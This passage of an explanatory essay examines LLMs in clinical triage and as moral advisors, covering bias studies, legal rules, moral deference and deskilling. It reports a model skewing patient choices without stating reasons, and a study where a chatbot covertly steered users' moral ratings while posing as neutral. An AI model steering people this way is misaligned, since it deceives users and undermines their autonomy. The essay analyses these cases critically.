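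Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, tested a GPT-5 chat model in October 2025 and found bias mostly in the opposite direction. In 30,618 comparisons, the model chose which of two patients should get a resource, such as a place on a home monitoring programme or a quick appointment with a specialist. The instructions said that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, so an unbiased model would have given each a 50% chance of being chosen. The table shows how far a single detail moved that figure, after averaging over which patient was listed first.

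| Detail about the patient | Compared with | Change in chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | +31 points |
| Black | White | +16 points |
| Asian | White | +13 points |
| High-status job | Hourly or service work | −20 points |
| Friend of the hospital's leadership | No connection | −19 points |
| Major donor | Not a donor | −18 points |

Hospitals have a history of giving important people special treatment, and this model did the opposite. Gandhi and Balas suggest that training against discrimination could plausibly have that effect, though they couldn't look inside the model to check. Some people would defend giving priority to groups that have had worse care in the past, but a hospital that wanted such a policy would have to adopt it openly and decide how much priority to give. Nobody had made those decisions here, and the model favoured a service worker over a surgeon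 without stating its reasons.

The model also favoured the patient listed first, choosing them 76.6% of the time, and 87.4% of the time in one scenario. No ethical theory supports this, and it could harm patients in a hospital that lists them alphabetically.

These figures probably overstate what would happen on a ward. The model had to choose between two patients with equal medical claims and couldn't declare a tie, so even a slight preference could determine its choice. Real patients usually differ in how ill they are, which should outweigh such a preference in many cases. The experiment never varied medical need, so we can't tell from it how many.

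Deleting race and income from the records only partly solves the problem. A model could guess both from an address or a language, and some background details matter medically. For instance, a homeless patient may have nowhere to recover after an operation. Human decisions are not a neutral standard either. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) examined emergency visits to a Boston hospital and warns that if researchers build tools from such records without knowing about the biases in them, the tools may reinforce existing inequalities.

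### Whether doctors catch wrong recommendations

Hospitals usually address these worries by keeping a doctor in charge of the decision. The studies above recorded only what the models recommended, not how often doctors would have followed the recommendations. Experiments on other medical decisions suggest that doctors are an unreliable safeguard.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. Showing them which parts of an X-ray the AI had relied on didn't significantly help, although this should have revealed that some of those parts were irrelevant.

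The form of the advice may matter more. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked clinicians and lay people whether to send medical help or the police to a man in a mental health crisis. Their AI was biased towards sending the police when the man was Black or Muslim. People who received a direct recommendation made biased decisions, but those who saw only a flag about the risk of violence decided much as they would have without the AI. This fits the finding that a recommendation can shift lay people's moral judgements even when it comes without reasons.

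A triage tool that displays "50 points more likely to survive with a ventilator" might therefore be safer than one that displays "give the ventilator to Patient A", even if both use the same model. It would also keep the choice between saving more lives and saving more life-years visible. But deciding this way would take longer, and emergency departments have little time.

Moral errors are also harder to catch than wrong diagnoses. A later scan or blood test may reveal a wrong diagnosis, but no test can show that a ventilator should have gone to a different patient. Unfairness is also hard to notice when a doctor sees one patient at a time. If a model recommends a CT scan for a wealthy patient, that may be sensible, but it is unfair if the model would not have recommended one for a poorer patient with the same symptoms. The doctor never sees that second recommendation, so somebody has to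 audit many cases together to find the unfairness.

### Letting the public set the priorities

If every triage system contains moral priorities, asking the public what they should be is one way to make them legitimate. Researchers have tried this with **kidney exchanges**, which arrange swaps between patients whose willing donors have the wrong blood or tissue type for them. In a swap between two patients, each receives a kidney from the other's donor. A computer looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

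Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's choices to break those ties. Their survey presented the eight kinds of patient that Dickerson and colleagues later put to LLMs. They turned people's choices into a score for each kind of patient, and the computer favoured higher scores when plans had equally many transplants.

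This is an attractive compromise, because the public's preferences never reduce the number of transplants. A computer has to break the ties, and if nobody specifies a rule, the result may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the records. Scores based on a survey can also be inspected, unlike the priorities of an LLM, so patients can object to the scores.

The method can turn a slight preference into an absolute one. Suppose 55% of people would give a kidney to a younger patient over an older one. The younger patient gets the higher score and so wins every tie, even though 45% of people would have chosen the older patient. A lottery that gave the younger patient a 55% chance would reflect public opinion better, but it would be harder to explain to the patient who lost.

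It is also doubtful whether people have settled preferences to measure. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) used interviews with lay people to examine the common assumption in such work that people hold stable, well-defined moral preferences about kidney allocation. Someone who must choose between two strangers described in three lines may be making up a view on the spot. They may also be unsure, and a survey that forces a choice records their uncertainty as a preference.

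The public may also be wrong. Most people in these surveys would favour a light drinker over a heavy one, and many doctors would refuse to prioritise patients on that basis. A hospital could leave alcohol use out of the survey, but experts would then be deciding which of the public's values count. That may well be the best arrangement, though it loses some of the democratic appeal of consulting the public.

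LLMs can learn part of what the public thinks. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 kidney decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more from each person. Training raised the share of choices the models predicted correctly from 54–58%, hardly better than guessing, to 69–77%. But a decision tree, a much simpler program that works through a short series of questions, predicted 78%. This is a good reason not to use an LLM for the job, since anyone can also read a decision tree and dispute its rules.

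The trained models did worst at recognising hard cases. When people had the option of flipping a coin, the models learned to choose it fairly often, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice. They also missed over three-quarters of the cases where the person had wanted to flip. A system like this would be bad at identifying which decisions to hand back to a human.

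### What hospitals use, and what the law requires

Most systems in use today advise staff, who make the decision. For example, some emergency departments use software that suggests how urgent a case is, and a nurse can overrule it. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* reports that hospitals are starting to use LLMs to draft notes, support diagnosis and educate patients, and predicts that LLMs will have more influence on clinical decisions as they become easier to deploy.

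Formulas have more influence over who gets an organ. A scoring system such as the UK's for livers largely determines who gets the first offer, although the surgeon can still turn the organ down. These formulas are older and simpler than LLMs, and officials publish and revise them. US kidney policy generally aims to get the most benefit from transplants while reducing racial and economic disparities, so policymakers have to trade these goals off in public.

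Annex III of the European Union's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended to evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* explains. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of 2026, a whole system counts as high-risk if one of its modules has a listed use, so a company can't avoid the rules by making triage part of a larger product.

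These duties won't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. For AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one.

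Some systems are hard to classify under the Act. Annex III refers to what a system is *intended* to do, so it fits a product sold for triage better than a general chatbot that a doctor consults for the same purpose. A program that ranks people on a kidney waiting list doesn't clearly count as triaging emergency patients, though it may be high-risk for another reason, such as being a medical device.

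In the United States, a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act makes healthcare providers responsible for discrimination that results from their use of AI decision support. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to run tests like those of Gandhi and Balas on any model they plan to use.

The EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to manage risks, check the quality of data and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on a system too much. But these are mostly rules about how to build and supervise a system. A company could follow all of them and still sell one product that gives a ventilator to a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old and another that does the opposite.

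## When is it wrong to rely on an AI's moral judgement?

It is wrong to rely on an AI's moral judgement when a mistake would harm someone else and no person has seriously checked the answer. Asking an AI for facts, or for help in applying values one already holds, is much easier to defend. Philosophers disagree about the cases in between, such as someone who lets a chatbot decide what they owe their parents. Many of their arguments are older than chatbots and apply equally to relying on a priest or a wise friend.

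### The case for an artificial moral advisor

An **artificial moral advisor** is an AI system that gives people moral guidance. *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (Savulescu and Maslen, 2015) proposed one that would monitor the conditions affecting a person's decisions, point out biases and suggest what to do. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) developed the idea from the observation that people often fall short of their own standards. For example, someone who cares about the environment may throw a cup in the wrong bin because they don't know what it's made of, and racial bias may distort the judgements of people who sincerely believe in equality. Governments fall short too. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not.

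Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would work out the user's values by asking what they think about various situations and finding rules that fit the answers. It would then gather the relevant facts and recommend an option. Its advice would have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", so its designers wouldn't have to settle which principles are correct. After consulting moral experts, they would add only a few limits, such as never recommending killing or theft. The advisor would always give the same advice for the same values and facts.

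On this view, the advisor increases people's autonomy, much as a map app helps them reach a place they have chosen. It could help them revise their values too. If a committed utilitarian gets advice to give half her income to charity and thinks that is far too much, she might decide to give more than she had planned, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Philosophers call the goal of this process **reflective equilibrium**, in which a person's principles and their judgements about particular cases fit together. An AI could also give careful advice to people who have nobody thoughtful to ask, or who are too ashamed to ask anyone they know.

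This is a good case for building such a system, but a weaker one for trusting today's chatbots. Some LLMs have reversed their verdicts when researchers reworded a question, and a general chatbot applies a mixture of values that its user never chose. People may also struggle to supply their own values. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), a later paper that Giubilini co-wrote, acknowledges that people's values often change and that people don't always recognise them.

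### Having the answer without the reasons

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. He thinks there is something wrong with getting moral beliefs from the app, even if moral truths exist and its answers are correct. How wrong it is depends on what the user takes from the app.

| What the user accepts | Example | Howell's name for it |
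|---|---|---|
| A fact that bears on a moral question | Fish can feel pain | Empirical deference |
| How the user's own values apply | Given your views on cruelty, you shouldn't eat this fish | Derivative deference |
| A new basic value | The suffering of animals matters | Foundational deference |

Howell sees little wrong with the top row and is more troubled by the lower ones. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would mostly fall in the middle row. A general chatbot can do all three in one paragraph, and the user may not notice when it moves from facts to values.

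*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) explains the problem in terms of moral understanding. Suppose a chatbot tells a landlord that it would be wrong to evict a tenant who is one month behind with the rent. To understand why, he has to be able to follow an explanation, give one in his own words and reach the right conclusion in similar cases. If he knows only that the chatbot called it wrong, he can't tell whether the same applies to a tenant who is six months behind and has stopped answering letters.

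Hills also argues that the landlord's decision has less moral worth, because he isn't acting on the reasons that make it right. Howell is more concerned with character. The landlord may accept that eviction would be wrong and still feel nothing for the tenant, so his new belief has no connection with his feelings or his other moral views. And if a second tenant asked why he had treated her differently, he could only say that the chatbot told him to.

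The obvious reply is that the first tenant still has a home, and Howell accepts this. He thinks someone who would find it very difficult to work out the answer should probably defer almost every time, because otherwise they risk doing something wrong. Hills likewise calls deference less than ideal but sometimes acceptable. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising its subtler forms. Jones thinks Peter should believe the women he knows when they call a man sexist, even if he can't see why.

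The philosopher Paulina Sliwa goes further, arguing that there is nothing wrong with moral deference in itself. In Hills's summary, Sliwa thinks the examples seem odd because the person deferring may be ignorant of something basic, trusting one side of a bitter dispute, or trying to avoid responsibility. These reasons explain much of the unease about Google Morals. But none of them applies to the landlord, who still won't know what to do about the next tenant, so Hills's point about understanding holds.

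Everything so far applies equally to human advisers. An AI even has an advantage, because it will keep explaining for as long as the landlord likes. But he may not ask it to, since recommendations without reasons swayed people about as much as reasoned ones in the experiments on deference.

It is harder to know when an AI deserves this kind of trust. Howell suggests that people can test an adviser on questions they can judge, then defer to the adviser on others. This is riskier with LLMs, because a model that does well on one kind of question may do badly on another. Some models, for example, did worse on cluttered cases. Peter also has a particular reason to trust the women, because they have experienced sexism, whereas an LLM has only learned about it from what people wrote.

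### Losing the skill

A landlord who defers to an AI once loses very little, but after ten years of deferring he may no longer be able to judge such cases at all. Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines **moral deskilling** as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. The idea comes from Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), whose examples include automated weapons and social robots. Vallor argues that people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and good character, so a technology that takes away the chance to practise those skills also threatens wisdom and character.

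Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare this with satellite navigation, citing research that links using it constantly to a poorer sense of direction. Drivers can manage despite that loss as long as their phones work. Moral skill is harder to replace, because people need it to notice that there is a question to ask. If the landlord no longer notices that his tenant is frightened, he won't think to ask a chatbot about her.

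The best reply is that the damage depends on how people use the advice. Someone who reaches a view first and then asks an AI to criticise it may get more practice than they would alone. Vallor also thinks technology could improve moral skills, but doubts that market and cultural forces currently favour this. Relying on a person can do the same damage, as with an adult who still asks his mother about everything. But a chatbot is always available, while his mother is sometimes busy or tired of the subject, and then he has to think for himself.

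Moral deskilling is still mostly a prediction. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the work on it. The review cites one classroom study that lacked full random assignment. Its modest result is consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflection. This is too little evidence to say how quickly moral skill fades, or whether it fades at all in people who use chatbots only occasionally.

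### One adviser for millions of people

Suppose 55% of people think that adults should take in a frail parent who can't live alone, and 45% disagree. Each year, a tenth of the people on each side ask for advice and adopt whatever answer they get. If they ask human advisers who are as divided as everyone else, the split stays at about 55 to 45. If they all ask an AI model that always recommends taking the parent in, the majority grows to 59.5% after one year and about 84% after ten.

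Real influence would be weaker than in the example, because people ignore a lot of advice and different models give different answers. But the example shows how a small effect can add up if it is always in the same direction. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments in which AI advice shifted individual judgements didn't track the opinions of a whole population.

Moral agreement can be good. The world is better, for example, for having fewer defenders of slavery. The danger is that people stop checking whether the views they share are right. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai draw on the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that everyone has a duty to use their own moral reasoning. In her view, a community works out moral questions together, and people who simply defer are free-riding on the others. If the authority they all follow is mistaken, there may be nobody left who can see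 the mistake.

Giubilini and Savulescu could answer that their advisor protects disagreement, because a Catholic and a utilitarian would get different advice from it. But Landes, Voinea and Uszkai point out that an advisor built on a user's existing values gives that user little reason to question them. Such an advisor may therefore make each user more fixed in their views, whereas a general chatbot may make people more alike.

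If a general chatbot does change people's opinions, its developer can influence the direction. In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) warns that these systems' ethical assumptions are usually not explicit, and that users and developers may both be unaware of a leaning such as ChatGPT's growing tendency to give utilitarian answers. He also fears that governments could use AI moral advice to steer public opinion.

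Chatbots can shape people's values, as churches, newspapers and parents do, and no developer could train a model with no moral leanings. But chatbot conversations are private and a company can change the advice for all its users overnight, whereas people generally know what a church stands for and everyone in the congregation hears the same sermon. Even an advisor that starts from the user's own values could change them. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that theirs might eventually act as a "persuader" and move users towards more objective moral codes, which someone who signed up for help with their own principles may not have agreed to.

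### Whether questions are safer than answers

One proposed remedy is an AI that asks questions and leaves the conclusion to the user. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* describes such a system, SocrAI, which expands on a 2020 design by Lara and the philosopher Jan Deckers. Like Socrates, it would keep asking users why they believe something. It would also point out missing evidence, vague terms and contradictions, and warn users about biases that might distort their judgement. The landlord would have to explain why one missed payment justifies eviction, and might discover that he had no good answer.

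Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour this approach. They distinguish telling someone that it is raining from pointing at the window so that the person can see the rain. An "authority machine" tells users what is right, while an "inspiration machine" points them to reasons they can judge for themselves. It therefore matters less whether an inspiration machine understands or means what it says.

Questions can also push people towards an answer. "Are you *sure* you want to order steak?" suggests that the person shouldn't. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" and gave it a user's rating, from 1 to 9, of how immoral some event was. The chatbot had to raise the rating if it was below 5 and lower it if it was above 5. Its instructions were to bring up serious ethical considerations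 through questions and comparisons, without revealing which way it was trying to move the rating. The researchers report lasting changes in people's moral values.

The study shows that Socratic questioning doesn't guarantee that users reach their own conclusions, because they can't tell an honest question from one chosen to sway them. It doesn't show that any company steers its users this way. If everyone used a coach with these instructions, opinions would also cluster in the middle of the scale.

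Lara and Deckers' design has a milder version of this problem. Their assistant would also check whether a user's conclusion is ethically plausible. *AI Moral Enhancement* notes that this brings in moral content, although the design presents it as neutral information. Somebody has to decide which conclusions are implausible enough for the assistant to question.

Questioning also helps people least when they have the best reasons to defer. Peter could answer many questions and still not see what the women see. Someone who has to decide within an hour whether to report a suspicion of child abuse needs a clear recommendation. A Socratic advisor is probably better for people with time and some ability to judge the issue, though the support for this comes more from the philosophy of learning than from trials.

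### Labels and several views

A company should probably at least tell people when advice comes from an AI, even though the label can put them off good advice. Readers choose the same advice slightly less often when they know an AI wrote it. Hiding the source would avoid this, but it would deceive them. For example, a woman who writes about her dying father may assume that whoever answers has lost someone too. Without knowing the source, she also can't look up the adviser's record, or ask who trained it and what they stood to gain.

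Labels don't give much protection, since they did little to reduce the influence of AI advice in the experiments on deference. Labelling advice still seems better, because a person can't complain about an adviser, or get a second opinion from a different kind of adviser, without knowing what it is. To judge advice on its merits, people could agree beforehand to read some of it without labels and learn the source before acting on it. Labels would also be more useful if they included the values the developer trained the model to favour and how often the model changes its verdict when someone rewords the question.

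An AI could also present several views. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest ranking the options by how well they fit the user's values. Showing the best case for each side would help against narrowing, since the user would at least know that the other side has one. But someone still has to choose which views to include, and some questions don't have two respectable sides. A list of views also makes it easy to pick the most convenient. The utilitarian who thinks giving half her income is too much might settle on a view that requires only a third, which may be a better principle or may just cost her less.

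Giving reasons for each view helps only if people examine those reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which reports an experiment on how AI affects moral decisions, warns that the reasons an AI gives can make the AI seem unbiased and so hide its influence.

### Who answers for the decision

When someone acts on an AI's moral judgement and causes harm, there may be a **responsibility gap**, meaning that nobody seems properly to blame. The user trusted the system, the developer couldn't have foreseen that particular answer, and punishing the software would achieve nothing. If the advice had come from a person, there would be someone besides the user to hold to account.

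The best reply is that people can be held responsible for choosing to delegate. A manager who follows a consultant's bad advice is still to blame, and lawmakers can decide in advance who is liable, as the United States has done for healthcare providers whose AI tools discriminate. This helps someone harmed by a decision get compensation, but it helps less if they want to know why the decision seemed right, because the reasons an AI writes out may not be what produced its answer.

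Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai report that the philosopher Eric Dietrich, by contrast, expects machines to become far better moral reasoners than people because they can be impartial and take in all the relevant information. They say he would let machines replace us.

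Even someone who doesn't share Dietrich's enthusiasm can see a drawback in the Pope's position. If a machine really did make fairer decisions than people, human oversight would sometimes make those decisions worse. But somebody would have to establish that the machine was fairer, and the people subject to its decisions would still deserve an explanation. For now, the more pressing problem is that a person who formally has the final say can have very little influence over the decision.

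In criminal sentencing, for example, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges could consult a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, but couldn't use it to decide whether to imprison the defendant or for how long. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because nobody else can see how much the score influenced the judge.

Suppose a court goes further and has an AI recommend sentences. Judge A reads the file, hears the defendant and writes down a provisional sentence before seeing the recommendation. Judge B sees the recommendation first and has to give reasons only for departing from it. B also has to decide 60 cases in a six-hour day, which leaves six minutes for each. Both judges sign every sentence, but B has little time to find grounds for disagreeing with the AI and can avoid writing reasons by agreeing with it.

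The court can't tell them apart by how often they follow the AI, because good recommendations deserve to win agreement. It could instead give both judges the same 500 old cases, with a serious mistake planted in 20 of the recommendations, such as counting another person's conviction against the defendant. The results might look like this:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed, out of 500 | 475 | 475 |
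| Flawed recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Sound recommendations rejected, out of 480 | 10 | 24 |

Judges A and B each follow 95% of the recommendations, but only A's final decision offers defendants much protection. B's may do more harm than good, because it can give the public false reassurance. A court could give B the same working conditions as A, but it would then need more judges, and it may have bought the system to save judges' time.

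Planted errors work less well for moral mistakes, such as giving too little weight to a defendant's remorse, because judges disagree about the right weight. To guard against moral mistakes, the court could require judges to explain each sentence to the defendant without mentioning the AI's recommendation. A judge who can't do this is in the same position as the landlord who knows only what the chatbot told him, but the stakes are higher because the defendant may go to prison.
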